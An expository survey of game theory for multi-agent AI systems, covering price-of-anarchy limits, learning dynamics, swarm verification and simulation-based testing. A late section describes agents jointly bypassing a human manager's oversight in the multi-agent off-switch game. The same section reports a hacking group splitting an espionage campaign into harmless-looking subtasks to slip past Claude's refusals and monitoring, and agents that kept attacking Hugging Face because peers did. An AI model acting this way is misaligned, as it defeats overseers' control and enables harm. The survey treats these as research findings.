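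In a very large population, one agent's switch hardly changes the load, so z + 1 becomes z. Since yz is never more than y² + z²/4, the parameters improve to λ = 1 and μ = 1/4, and the limit falls to 4/3. Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved this value for road traffic in 2002. Piliouras and colleagues note that finite games approach it as their populations grow.

The ten agents on the shared server also have a ratio of 4/3. The general limit of 5/2 would allow them a total wait of 18.75 hours, but their total can never exceed ten hours because no agent waits more than an hour. The general limit is higher because it has to cover the worst network of its kind, and some networks reach it. When agents each choose one server from a common set with straight-line delays, the ratio is at most 4/3 in any equilibrium where every agent sticks to its server.

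That lower limit can fail if agents randomise. Suppose four agents share six servers, and a server with x users makes each wait x hours. In one equilibrium, the agents settle on separate servers and each waits an hour. In another, every agent picks a server at random each round and waits 1.5 hours on average.

### Checking the conditions

A designer can often prove a tighter limit by testing the inequality on one particular system. With twenty agents and the same shared server, the lowest total wait is 17.5 hours. The proof uses the inequality only for the optimal s*. In that case, λ = 0.6 and μ = 0.5 satisfy it for every number of users, so the average total wait is at most 21 hours plus twice the agents' combined regret. If each agent's regret is three minutes a round, the limit is 23 hours. The twenty agents that swing together have an average total wait of 30 hours, but their combined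 regret is 10 hours, so their limit is 41 hours.

To use the limit, the designer has to measure regret and delays. The designer can calculate regret from the agents' logs. The limit holds whenever regret is low, whatever the reason, so it also applies to LLM agents that follow written instructions.

Delays need more care because a sensible formula can break the condition on a and b. Piliouras and colleagues describe a machine that needs one second for the first task and two for each further one, including a second of setup. Its delay for x tasks is 2x − 1 seconds, so b is negative. They prove that no single limit covers all straight-line delays that are positive and rising at every possible load. In their two-agent example, each agent's delay is 1 in one equilibrium and w in another, where w can be arbitrarily large.

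Designers can still calculate a limit for the delays they have measured. If every resource has a delay of 2x − 1, the game is smooth with λ = 13/5 and μ = 2/5, so the limit is λ/(1 − μ) = 13/3. Steeper delays weaken the guarantee. For polynomial delays with no negative coefficients, the limit grows exponentially with the highest power, but it does not depend on the number of agents or the size of the network.

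The limits weaken gradually if agents are only roughly in equilibrium. If no agent's delay is more than 10% above what it could get by switching, the limit of 5/2 rises to about 2.9. Another limit is that, with straight-line delays, the total delay at equilibrium never exceeds the lowest possible total for twice as many agents. In the ten-agent example, the worst equilibrium total is 10 hours, which is below the 17.5 hours that twenty agents would need at best.

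Agents may also have preferences that the others cannot see. *The Price of Anarchy in Games of Incomplete Information* (Roughgarden, 2014) proves that smoothness limits still hold if those preferences are statistically independent, but finds no general extension to correlated preferences. Assistants whose users all face the same deadline would have correlated preferences.

Some games are not smooth for any λ and μ. For example, when agents build a network by choosing their own links, an agent that switches alone to its part of the best plan may disconnect itself from the network, because the others have not built the links the plan relies on. If being disconnected has infinite cost, the left side of the inequality is infinite too.

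### A guarantee of half the best value

Many designers want to raise a value instead of lowering a cost. Suppose each agent chooses items, such as locations to search, and the collective value W depends on all the items chosen. Adrian Vetta proved in 2002 that every equilibrium achieves at least half the highest possible W if

- adding items never lowers W, and an item adds no more to a larger collection than to a smaller one;
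- each agent's reward is at least what W would lose without that agent;
- the rewards add up to no more than W.

Games that meet these conditions are called valid utility games. The half comes from comparing an equilibrium s with the best outcome s*. If the items from s* are added to s one agent at a time, the value ends up at W(s*) or more, so the additions are worth at least W(s*) − W(s) in total. Because of diminishing returns, an agent that switched alone to its part in s* would contribute at least as much as it adds in this sequence. In equilibrium no agent gains by such a switch, so current rewards total at least W(s*) − W(s). They also total at most W(s), so W(s) is at least half of W(s*). Agents with low regret achieve the same share on average, apart from a small term for their regret.

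Difference rewards meet all the conditions whenever returns diminish. They meet the second by definition. They meet the third because, when agents join a team one at a time, each adds at least as much as it would if it joined last.

An equilibrium can fall short of the best total, as in this example with two rovers. The first rover can reach a token worth 10 and another worth 9. The second can reach the same token worth 10 and another worth 1. If the first takes the 10 and the second takes the 1, neither gains by switching alone, and the total is 11. The best total is 19, so the rovers achieve 58% of it.

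Tasks that require teamwork can break the guarantee. The planner and solver that earn 1 only by working together break the third condition, because their difference rewards add up to 2. Both doing nothing is also an equilibrium. A designer can look for this problem by running sample tasks with smaller and larger teams and checking whether an agent ever adds more to the larger team.

In suitable classes of these games, running two copies of every agent raises the guarantee from half to two-thirds of the original optimum, and running three copies raises it to three-quarters. The guarantee of half also applies to agents that bid for many computing slots in separate second-price auctions. This requires that extra slots have diminishing returns for each agent, and that an agent's bids for any set of slots never add up to more than the set is worth to it.

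### When selfish moves must come to an end

Low regret limits the average cost, but the agents may keep changing their behaviour for ever. In a potential game, the kind that Mguni and colleagues' proof assumes, they eventually settle if they move one at a time. The game's potential, Φ, changes by exactly as much as the cost of whichever agent switches:

Φ(s) − Φ(s′ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) = Cᵢ(s) − Cᵢ(s′ᵢ, s₋ᵢ).

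Every congestion game has a potential, Φ. For each resource, Φ adds up the delay with one user, with two users, and so on up to the current number. When k of the ten agents use the shared server, Φ = (1 + 2 + … + k)/10 + (10 − k).

| Agents on the shared server (k) | Potential (hours) | Total wait (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.0 | 7.6 |
| 5 | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| 6 | 6.1 | 7.6 |
| 8 | 5.6 | 8.4 |
| 9 | 5.5 | 9.1 |
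| 10 | 5.5 | 10.0 |

The sixth agent to join saves 0.4 hours, and the potential falls by 0.4. Since every selfish improvement lowers the potential, the agents can never return to an earlier arrangement. There are 1,024 possible arrangements, so the improvements must eventually stop. They can stop only where no agent gains by switching. The potential is lowest with nine or ten users, while the total wait is lowest with five, so convergence does not guarantee a good result. With difference rewards, the total wait acts as the potential.

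Convergence can take a number of moves that grows exponentially with the number of agents, even with linear delays. *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* shows that good outcomes can arrive much sooner. For a given starting point, if the agent with the most to gain always moves next, the number of rounds in which total cost exceeds a limit slightly above λ/(1 − μ) times the optimum grows only in proportion to the number of agents. Choosing the next agent at random works almost as well. The rounds above this limit need not all come at the start, however.

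These results require the game to have a potential function. Valid utility games do not always have one, and in some of them, agents that always switch to their best response never achieve more than 1/k of the optimum, where k is the number of agents.

A designer can test for a potential by taking two agents through a loop of switches and adding up their gains and losses, which must total zero for every such loop in a potential game. Suppose five other agents are on the shared server. The first agent joins and saves 0.4 hours, and the second joins and saves 0.3. The first then leaves and loses 0.3, and the second leaves and loses 0.4, so the total is zero. Jobs of different sizes can break this condition, and some games with unequal loads have no stable arrangement. It is easier to ensure that agents move one at a time, because an operator can let them switch only in turn.

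### Singling out one equilibrium

Even when the worst equilibrium is bounded, agents still need a way to choose among equilibria. In *DICE*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that teams of LLM agents are unstable partly because they have several workable conventions and no rule for selecting one. For example, one agent may divide up a task while another expects to debate it.

To fix this, they add a bonus for randomness to each agent's reward. The bonus is a number α, the temperature, times the entropy of the agent's policy, which measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices. If Q(a) is the reward an agent expects from action a, its best policy is then to choose a with probability proportional to exp(Q(a)/α). At a high temperature, each agent reacts only mildly to changes in the others' behaviour, so the agents cannot lock one another into different conventions.

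Xie and colleagues prove that exactly one equilibrium exists if the lowest temperature exceeds L, a measure of how strongly the agents' incentives depend on one another's policies. Under further conditions, small training steps bring the agents closer to it at a steady rate. The designer has to control either the agents' training or the program that selects their actions.

In one example, two agents each earn 1 if both choose left, 0.7 if both choose right, and nothing if they differ. At low temperatures there are three equilibria, one near each matching choice and an unstable one between them. Above a temperature of about 0.261, only the equilibrium that favours left remains. Just above this threshold, each agent earns about 0.95 on average. A simpler theorem in the same paper guarantees uniqueness only above 0.425, where the agents make different choices from each other a quarter of the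 time and earn about 0.75. Setting the temperature by the theorem instead of by direct calculation would therefore reduce their reward by about a fifth.

Randomness has the opposite effect on the shared server, where selfish agents crowd together. The ten agents have a single equilibrium at any temperature above 0.025 hours. At a temperature of 0.05 hours, each agent uses the shared server 89% of the time and the total wait averages 9.1 hours. At 0.5 hours, these figures fall to 65% and 8.0 hours.

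It is difficult to check whether language models meet the condition. Xie and colleagues estimated L directly only in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see one another's cards but not their own. They kept two language models fixed and trained a small added network to select the models' actions. The temperature exceeded the estimated L after about 20 rounds of training, and the margin settled near 0.074.

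Estimating L was too resource-intensive in their larger tests, so they monitored how far the policies drifted during training. The condition requires small drift, but small drift does not guarantee that the condition holds. On six reasoning and planning benchmarks, their methods improved average scores by 4.3 percentage points with fixed models and 8.5 with retrained ones. These gains are evidence that the methods work, but not that the teams had a unique equilibrium. Even a unique equilibrium could still be bad, and the paper's regret bound does not rule this out because it compares the agents with the selected equilibrium, not with the best possible outcome.

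### Approximating very large populations

A designer cannot follow thousands of agents individually. A mean-field approximation replaces the other agents with the fraction that takes each action. The designer calculates an agent's best policy given those fractions, then looks for fractions that stay the same when every agent follows its best policy. The method assumes that agents are alike, or fall into a few types, and affect one another only through these fractions.

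Suppose the shared server's capacity grows with the population, so that the wait there is f hours when a fraction f of the agents use it. The other agents wait an hour, so the average wait is f² + (1 − f) hours. This average is lowest, at 0.75 hours, when half the agents use the server. Selfish agents all use it and wait an hour, which is 4/3 of the lowest average. We can calculate this ratio without listing any joint actions.

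In a finite population, the fractions fluctuate. If N agents independently use the server with probability p, the standard deviation of the fraction is

√(p(1 − p)/N).

If each agent chooses between two options by tossing a fair coin, the fraction choosing either option has a standard deviation of 0.16 with ten agents, 0.016 with a thousand and 0.0016 with a hundred thousand. If costs change smoothly with the fractions, the error in an agent's predicted cost is typically of order 1/√N, and an agent that follows its mean-field policy can gain only about that much by deviating. Predictions of averages can be more accurate. With coin tosses, the average wait exceeds the predicted 0.75 hours by only 0.25/N hours, or 0.025 hours for ten agents. In games with many steps, errors can build up over time.

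Independence is the assumption most likely to fail when agents run on the same model. If the choices of any two agents have a correlation of 0.01, the fraction of agents making a given choice keeps fluctuating by about 0.05 however many agents there are. A designer can detect this correlation by running populations of several sizes. Four times as many agents should halve the fluctuations. If the fluctuations stop shrinking as the population grows, the agents share a source of randomness that the approximation leaves out. Even an accurate mean-field equilibrium may be unstable, so the designer also has to check whether learning agents reach it.

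### Checking a swarm of any size

Some requirements must hold every time, such as never having two robots in the same restricted area at once, so a limit on the average outcome is not enough. Model checking tests such a requirement by exploring every state a model of the system can reach. The number of states grows quickly with the number of agents, and ten agents with eight states each already have more than a billion joint states. Showing that the requirement holds for ten agents also does not prove that it holds for eleven.

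Where one exists, a cutoff solves both problems. A cutoff is a number of agents such that, if the property holds for that many, it holds for any larger number. In *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013) study identical agents with finitely many states, where either one agent acts alone or all take the same action together. They prove that, for a broad class of properties, the cutoff is the number of agents the property mentions.

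In their example, each robot moves along its own track from position 0, with a sensor that can be wrong by one position. A robot must not halt at positions 0 or 1, and must halt before it passes position 4. Its rule is to halt when the sensor reads 3 or more. At position 1 the sensor reads at most 2, so the robot never halts too early, and at position 4 it reads at least 3, so the robot never passes that position. Each property concerns a single robot, so checking one robot proves both properties for any number of robots.

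Another property involves two robots. When one has halted, it can be certain that the other is between positions 2 and 4. The program confirmed this for two robots in under 0.1 seconds, which proves it for every larger group. Ordinary model checking had not finished building the model for 90 robots after an hour. The two-robot check also showed that a halted robot cannot be certain the other has halted, because their sensors may differ.

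The proof works because an extra robot can copy one of those already there, so it neither adds to nor restricts what the others can do. This excludes many systems in which the number of agents matters. For example, the proof does not cover a limit of five agents on the shared server, because whether another agent may join depends on how many are already there.

Later methods relax some of these restrictions. *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2015) checks a smaller model that represents a swarm of any size. Counter abstraction records how many agents are in each state, or only whether there are any, instead of following individuals. *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) searches backwards from unsafe states, such as two agents in a restricted area, to see whether any number of agents could reach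 them. Kouvaros and Lomuscio's *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms* gives a procedure for deciding whether a swarm has a given emergent property, and applies it to an algorithm that keeps robots together.

When agents act at random and their number is unknown, the general problem is undecidable, so no procedure works for every system. In *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, Lomuscio and Pirovano offer a method that settles only some cases.

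Neural networks are harder to verify because their inputs can vary continuously, which leaves no finite list of states to check. Many small control networks use units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Once a verifier fixes which units are active, the network becomes a set of linear equations. But twenty units have about a million on-off patterns, and the number of patterns multiplies with every agent and time step.

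*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) applies this approach to several agents that act in an uncertain environment and whose neural networks have memory. It proves that verifying properties over unlimited time is undecidable in general. Its procedures examine runs of limited length but can still settle some of those properties, for instance by finding a condition that every step preserves. *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, by Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, covers any number of identical agents that perceive with a neural network but choose actions with ordinary code. It checks properties over a limited number of steps.

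A proof about a model applies to the real system only if the model includes everything the agents can do. *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024) addresses this by using simple and detailed simulations to set the numbers in its formal model, then comparing the results with those from real robots. Such tests can expose a wrong assumption but cannot rule out behaviour that never occurred in them.

Language models are far larger than the networks these methods suit, and text is hard to describe with a few equations. A designer can instead verify the ordinary code around a model and assume that the model may choose any action the code permits. If a designer proves that the shared server's code refuses a sixth job, that limit holds however the agents behave, provided they cannot reach the server another way.

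## Why general guarantees fail

A bound on the price of anarchy applies only if the agents reach an equilibrium or keep their regret low, and agents that learn may do neither. On the shared server, the same toll can produce the best possible result or the worst, depending on how strongly the agents react to the previous round.

### A toll that works only for slow learners

In the large-population version of the server example, the wait on the shared server is x hours when a share x of the agents use it, and the average wait is lowest, at 0.75 hours, when x = 0.5. A toll worth 0.5 hours makes the shared and private servers equally attractive at that point. After each round, agents move towards the cheaper option in proportion to the difference in cost:

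x(t+1) = x(t) + η(0.5 − x(t)),

with x kept between 0 and 1. The number η is the step size. If the shared server was cheaper by 0.1 hours, its share of the agents rises by 0.1η.

Each round multiplies the gap between x and 0.5 by 1 − η. If η is between 0 and 2, the gap shrinks and the toll works. If η is above 2, every overshoot is larger than the last. With η = 2.5 and a start of 0.6, the population behaves as follows.

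| Round | Share on the shared server | Average wait (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 |

From round 4 on, all the agents switch back and forth together, and each waits an hour, as it would if the shared server did not exist.

This does not contradict the bounds for agents with low regret, because these agents' regret per round never falls. They incur the time penalty every second round, so they spend an average of 1.25 hours per round. Using the same server every round would have taken an agent 1 hour on average, whichever server it was, so each agent's regret is a quarter of an hour per round.

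Long-run averages hide the problem because they exactly match the equilibrium. On average, half the agents use the shared server, and each option takes 1 hour, including the toll. An operator who monitored only those averages would conclude that the toll was working.

### Steeper delays make the swings worse

Piliouras and colleagues prove a similar result for two identical routes, where a route used by a share x of the population has a delay of xᵖ. Their agents use multiplicative weights, a standard learning program that shifts some probability away from slower routes after each round. An even split is the only equilibrium and the optimum. It is stable if the effective step size is below 2ᵖ⁺¹/p. Above that value, the population eventually alternates between two uneven splits. With very large steps, almost everyone takes the same route in each round, so the delay is close to 1 instead of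 (1/2)ᵖ, and the average delay approaches 2ᵖ times the optimum.

| Power of the delay (p) | Step size at which the even split becomes unstable | Cost relative to the optimum with very large steps | Highest ratio for any equilibrium in a large population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 1.63 |
| 4 | 8 | 16 | 2.15 |

The last column gives the price of anarchy for all networks whose delays are polynomials of that power with no negative coefficients. With fourth-power delays, a designer who relied on this column would expect at most about twice the optimal delay, but could get 16 times the optimal delay.

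If delays depend on the number of users instead of their share, the effective step size is roughly the programmed learning rate multiplied by Nᵖ, where N is the number of agents and p is the power to which the delays grow. A system can therefore become unstable just by adding agents. With linear delays and a learning rate of 0.01, the even split stops being stable at about 400 agents. With fourth-power delays, doubling the population multiplies the effective step size by 16.

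### Worst cases that learning avoids

Worst-case bounds can also be too pessimistic. The limit of 5/2 for straight-line delays cannot be lowered, because some games reach it. In a well-known example, each of three agents has its own pair of servers, and the wait on a server is one hour for each agent using it. An agent can run its job on its own pair, or on three of the four servers that belong to the others. If all three use their own pairs, each waits 2 hours in total. If all three use the others' servers, each waits 5 hours. An agent that then switches back to its own pair while the others stay put still waits 5 hours, because the others are using that pair. This is therefore an equilibrium, and its total wait is 5/2 times the lowest possible.

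This equilibrium is fragile. One agent can return to its own pair without losing any time, and each of the others can then save 2 hours by doing the same. Once a second agent has returned, the third can save 4 hours by returning too. Agents that experiment even slightly will therefore leave the equilibrium.

Piliouras and colleagues prove that the standard worst-case examples share this weakness. The inequality in the proof holds with equality only if the examples leave agents indifferent between a bad action and a good one. Agents whose learning steadily lowers the game's potential then move away from the bad equilibrium from almost every starting point. In the three-agent game, the potential is highest at that equilibrium.

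Some bad equilibria are stable, however. When ten agents can use the shared server without a toll, the potential is lowest when nine or ten of them use it, so selfish learning leads to the worst result. A designer can distinguish stable equilibria from unstable ones by starting simulated agents from many points and counting how often they end up in each equilibrium.

Piliouras and colleagues also object to measuring inefficiency as a ratio. If every job on the ten-agent system took an extra hour, whichever server it used, the agents would behave as before, but the price of anarchy would fall from 10/7.5 (1.33) to 20/17.5 (1.14). Selfish behaviour would still waste 2.5 hours, so the difference is a safer figure to report than the ratio.

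Low regret also has a weakness, because agents can achieve it while behaving in plainly foolish ways. Suppose two agents swap between servers A and B every round and never meet. Sharing a server would delay each agent by an hour, and using one alone causes no delay, but both agents add a pointless pause of 0.1 hours every round. If an agent had always used the same server without pausing, it would have waited 0.5 hours per round on average, because the other agent would have been there half the time. Both agents therefore have negative regret, although each could have saved 0.1 hours every round by skipping the pause.

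Piliouras and colleagues prove that this can happen in games with linear delays even when regret falls at the fastest possible rate. They chose the learning programs to produce this outcome, so the proof doesn't show whether common programs would produce it too.

### Chaos in randomly drawn games

The unstable toll at least produces a regular cycle. Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, found that learning is often far less regular. They drew the payoffs of two-player games at random and gave each player 50 possible moves. Each player keeps a score Q for every move and updates it at each step:

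Q(t+1) = (1 − α)Q(t) + the move's average payoff against the opponent's current policy.

The player then chooses each move with probability proportional to exp(βQ). The number α sets how quickly the player forgets, and β sets how strongly a small lead in score affects its choice.

The result depended mainly on memory and on how the two players' payoffs were related. When one player's gain was close to the other's loss and memory was short, the policies usually settled. When the payoffs were unrelated and memory was long, they usually cycled or became chaotic. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting point grow exponentially, so long-range prediction fails even though the rule involves no chance. A move could be very likely for a short time and then fall to a probability as low as 10⁻⁷².

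Some runs followed a complicated path for a long time and then suddenly settled. In chaotic runs, payoffs stayed fairly steady for long stretches and then fluctuated in bursts. Anyone who tests such a system only briefly can therefore mistake slow convergence for failure to converge, or a quiet period for stability.

An observer with enough data can learn to predict a cycle, or chaos that involves only a few independent quantities. Galla and Farmer often found chaos that involves many more, and predicting it would take an unrealistic amount of data. They conjecture that some games are unlearnable, meaning that every learning program would end in this kind of chaos.

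These games were generated at random, not built to be difficult, so a designer cannot dismiss the result as a rare exception. But a designed system may have structure that most random games lack. Many resource-sharing problems, for example, have a potential function.

### Questions that no program can answer

Chaos and low regret can occur together. In *Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex*, Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2021) studied replicator dynamics, in which the share of each action grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the average payoff. These dynamics are the limit of multiplicative weights as the step size shrinks to zero, and their average regret always vanishes. The researchers proved that, in a suitable two-player game, the dynamics can imitate essentially any smooth system that changes over time. One example reproduces the Lorenz system, the standard illustration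 of the butterfly effect.

A computer is also a system that changes over time, and *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete* (Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras, 2022) uses this to construct a game in which learning can carry out any computation. The proof starts from equations, published by other mathematicians in 2021, that describe motion on a sphere in 18-dimensional space. Each input to a computer program corresponds to a starting point on the sphere, and each possible output corresponds to a region that the motion enters exactly when the program stops with that output. Andrade and colleagues extend the equations so that motion anywhere in the space approaches the sphere, then translate them exactly into replicator dynamics on the game's payoff table.

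Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Therefore, no procedure can determine, for every starting point in the constructed game, whether learning will ever reach a given region. The same is true of some questions about the Game of Life. The result about learning also rules out a general test of whether learning will converge to an equilibrium.

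This result has narrow practical reach. The proof guarantees only that a suitable game exists with at most about 10¹⁷ actions, though Andrade and colleagues expect far fewer would be enough. The question may be easy to answer for particular games. It also concerns unlimited time, so a designer can still find out what happens in the next million rounds by simulating them. For multiplicative weights with a fixed step size, Andrade and colleagues proved only that learning can carry out computations of limited length, and they left open whether it can simulate every computer.

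### No rule reaches equilibrium in every game

*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) proves that no learning rule can reach a Nash equilibrium in every game if the rule must be continuous, deterministic and dependent only on the agents' current policies. Designers therefore cannot rely on a better rule of this kind to avoid these problems in every game.

The counterexample from Milionis and colleagues is a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibria form a closed loop with six sides. This loop has a hole in the middle, but the set of all possible pairs of policies has no holes. If learning led from every starting point to the loop, it would in effect squeeze the whole set onto the loop, and the two would have the same basic shape. Some starting points must therefore lead elsewhere. The researchers make this argument precise with the Conley index,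 which describes the shape of a set that attracts its surroundings.

The exact result depends on a coincidence in the payoffs, since almost any small change to them would break up the loop. A second result does not depend on this coincidence. It states that, for a range of similar games, no rule of this kind has the set of approximate equilibria as its long-run behaviour. With payoffs between 0 and 1, this holds even if "approximate" means that an agent could still gain up to about 0.09 by switching.

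Both results require learning to converge to the equilibria as a set. They don't apply to a rule that picks one equilibrium and moves every pair of policies straight towards it, but using such a rule requires finding that equilibrium first. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) shows that this is the real obstacle, because anyone who could compute the direction of movement from two different points could find the equilibrium by extending the two lines until they crossed. Finding an equilibrium is the defining problem of a class called PPAD, and most computer scientists believe that no fast method solves it for every game.

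Biggar and colleagues conjecture that the same obstacle affects all such rules, meaning that if a rule had steps that were quick to compute and reached an equilibrium in every game, every problem in PPAD would have a fast solution. The conjecture doesn't follow directly from the difficulty of finding equilibria, because a rule with quick steps might need an astronomical number of them. They prove a weaker version for rules that come with an easily computed measure of progress. They also show that the usual method of proof, which treats the rule as a black box and queries it, is unlikely to settle the full conjecture.

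Some rules avoid the theorem by using chance, such as one cited by Milionis and colleagues that almost certainly reaches an approximate equilibrium. Rules that keep regret low also avoid it, because they are only meant to reach the larger set of coarse correlated equilibria. A designer who controls training can change the game, as Xie and colleagues do by adding a bonus for randomness. But a designer cannot assume that agents will eventually find an equilibrium just because one exists.

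### Safe agents can form an unsafe group

Guarantees can fail even if agents reason perfectly and have nothing to learn, because a group can lack a property that a designer has verified in each agent separately. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves this for corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people oversee it and switch it off.

In the single-agent version of their game, an agent can act, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off. It is unsure how valuable its action would be, while the person knows the value but sometimes makes mistakes. Waiting helps the agent because the person will probably block a harmful action. If the agent's estimate has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and β measures how error-prone the person is, the agent prefers to wait exactly when

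|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β).

An agent therefore defers if it is uncertain enough, and stops deferring if it is confident or thinks the person unreliable.

Agrawal and colleagues then consider two agents that each control an advertising campaign under one manager. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and their joint value is 0.4 times the first campaign's value plus 0.6 times the second's. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48. With σ and β both equal to 1, the limit is 0.5, so either agent alone would wait. The table shows what the first agent expects to gain in each situation.

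| First agent's choice | Second agent acts | Second agent waits | Second agent is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | −0.10 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Wait | −0.18 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Switch off | −0.48 | 0.01 | 0 |

The first agent prefers to wait only if the second is off. If the second is on, waiting would let the manager run the second campaign alone, which the first agent expects to be harmful. The second agent would wait if the first did, but once the first acts, the second expects 0.10 from acting and only 0.03 from waiting. The only equilibrium without randomising is therefore for both to bypass the manager. Yet both agents expect to do better if both wait, with the first getting 0.39 instead of −0.10 and the second 0.40 instead of 0.10.

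The change occurs because the shared budget reduces the first agent's uncertainty more than it reduces the expected gain. Under the formula, if the second campaign is already running, the first adds 0.4 times the difference between the two values. The first agent expects this to be 0.384, down from 0.48, but the limit for waiting falls much further, from 0.5 to 0.16.

Corrigibility carries over to a group of any size if the value of joint action is the sum of the separate values, because the other agents' contributions then cancel out of each agent's comparison. Even a small departure from this sum can make corrigibility fail. If running both campaigns adds a fixed bonus of 0.15, an agent that expects 0.4 from its own campaign expects it to add 0.55, and no longer waits. Separate budgets may therefore improve oversight more than further work on either agent.

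In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues describe two national cyber-defence systems that each gain 6 if both wait and 3 if both act. If only one acts, it gains 4 and the other gains 2. Both waiting is an equilibrium, but so is both acting, because a system that waits while the other acts gains 2 instead of 3. Reliable communication might be enough to solve this problem, whereas the advertising agents need different payoffs.

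These models have a single decision and two agents who know each other's beliefs. They are enough to prove that corrigibility can be lost in a group, but they don't measure how often this happens with trained models. The evidence about other safety properties is more direct. Anderson describes a hacking group that used Anthropic's model Claude for espionage in 2025. The group split its campaign into tasks that looked harmless and gave them to separate subagents. No single request revealed the harm, so the group avoided both Claude's refusals and Anthropic's monitoring.

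Misbehaviour can also spread among agents. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, some justified continuing by noting that their peers were doing it. Anderson cautions that the agents probably found the others' messages only because they were already looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had also switched off its monitoring for the tests, so the incident is a poor guide to how agents would behave in an ordinary deployment.

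### How far the failures reach

Many of these results concern worst cases, and designers can choose better-behaved games. Biggar and colleagues list three classes of games in which some learning rules are known to converge: potential games, two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and two-player games in which one player has only two actions. But the server with the toll is also a potential game, and it still fails when agents take large steps. A designer therefore has to check both the game and how the agents learn.

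The toll would have worked if the agents had learned in small enough steps. Piliouras and colleagues accept that a suitable step size exists but doubt that independent agents would find it, since it depends on the total population and on how steeply delays rise. Small steps also slow learning. With ten routes and fourth-power delays, they estimate that a standard guarantee would take on the order of 100 million rounds. Their doubt matters most when agents have different owners, because an owner who trains all the agents can set the step size and test it at full scale.

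An operator who controls access can limit how quickly agents switch servers without knowing how they learn. Suppose every agent always wants to switch to whichever server was cheaper in the previous round, but the operator lets only a random tenth of them switch each round. Once the share of agents on the shared server is close to one half, it stays within about 0.05 of that level, and the average wait stays below 0.76 hours.

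Designers can also predict where learning ends up instead of predicting equilibria. An attractor is a set of states that the system moves toward from a range of starting points. In the toll example, the jump between 0 and 1 is an attractor, and the system ends up there from every starting point except exactly 0.5. This attractor gives the correct average wait of 1 hour, while the equilibrium gives 0.75. Biggar and colleagues propose defining the outcome of a game as the probability of ending in each attractor, given a distribution of starting points. They conjecture that fast methods can find the attractors of replicator dynamics, but this is unproven.

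LLM agents fit all of this theory poorly. The results about learning assume that a list of probabilities describes an agent completely and that a fixed rule turns one list into the next. An LLM agent chooses, often at random, from too many possible texts to list, and its choice depends on everything in its context. If its weights stay fixed while it operates, it adapts only through what it reads and remembers. A designer could treat the whole context as the agent's state, but there would be far too many states to analyse.

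The impossibility theorem does not cover agents with memory and randomness, and the convergence proofs for potential games do not cover LLM agents. LLM agents also have no step size to reduce. One message from another agent may leave an LLM agent's behaviour unchanged or reverse it, and changing the model or prompt can alter which of these happens. Regret bounds still apply, because the operator can calculate regret from the agents' actions alone, but they hold only for the period measured.

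## Testing a population of agents before release

A designer who cannot prove how agents will behave together can still run them together and measure what happens. This works even for agents that no theorem describes, including LLM agents, but the results cover only the strategies, partners and group sizes that the designer tries.

### Turning simulations into a game

Empirical game-theoretic analysis applies game theory to systems that are too complicated to write down as equations. As Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, describe it, the analyst

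1. lists strategies that the agents might use;
2. simulates each combination of those strategies many times;
3. enters each strategy's average payoff in a table;
4. looks for combinations in which no agent gains by switching, or works out how a population would shift towards strategies that earn more;
5. adds new strategies and repeats the process.

Suppose two agents share a job queue. Each can wait for its turn or poll the queue, which means constantly checking whether a slot is free. The simulations give these average payoffs.

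| First agent | Second agent | First agent's payoff | Second agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | Waits | 3 | 3 |
| Polls | Waits | 4 | 1 |
| Waits | Polls | 1 | 4 |
| Polls | Polls | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Each agent earns more by polling, whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other waits, and 1.5 instead of 1 if the other polls. Both agents therefore poll, and their total payoff is 3 instead of the 6 they would get if both waited.

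A fee above 1 for polling makes waiting the better choice whether the other agent polls or waits. A fee between 0.5 and 1 does so only when the other agent polls. At 0.75, for example, polling earns less than waiting against an agent that polls (0.75 instead of 1), but more against one that waits (3.25 instead of 3). At that fee, about half the agents in a large population would end up polling if they met in random pairs and gradually copied whatever earned more.

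The averages in the table contain sampling error. *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues, 2019) proves that with enough runs, the equilibria of the table are very likely to be approximate equilibria of the simulated game. For example, if each average is within 0.2 of its true value, the estimated gain from switching is wrong by at most 0.4. Polling gains at least 0.5, so it would still be the better choice. If payoffs in each run lie between 0 and 5, a standard statistical bound guarantees this accuracy with 95% confidence after about 1,600 runs of each combination.

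The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of strategies. Ten interchangeable agents have 11 combinations with two strategies, 1,001 with five, and 92,378 with ten. Checking a single candidate takes much less computation. If all ten agents use the same one of five strategies, the analyst needs to simulate only that combination and the four in which one agent switches to another strategy.

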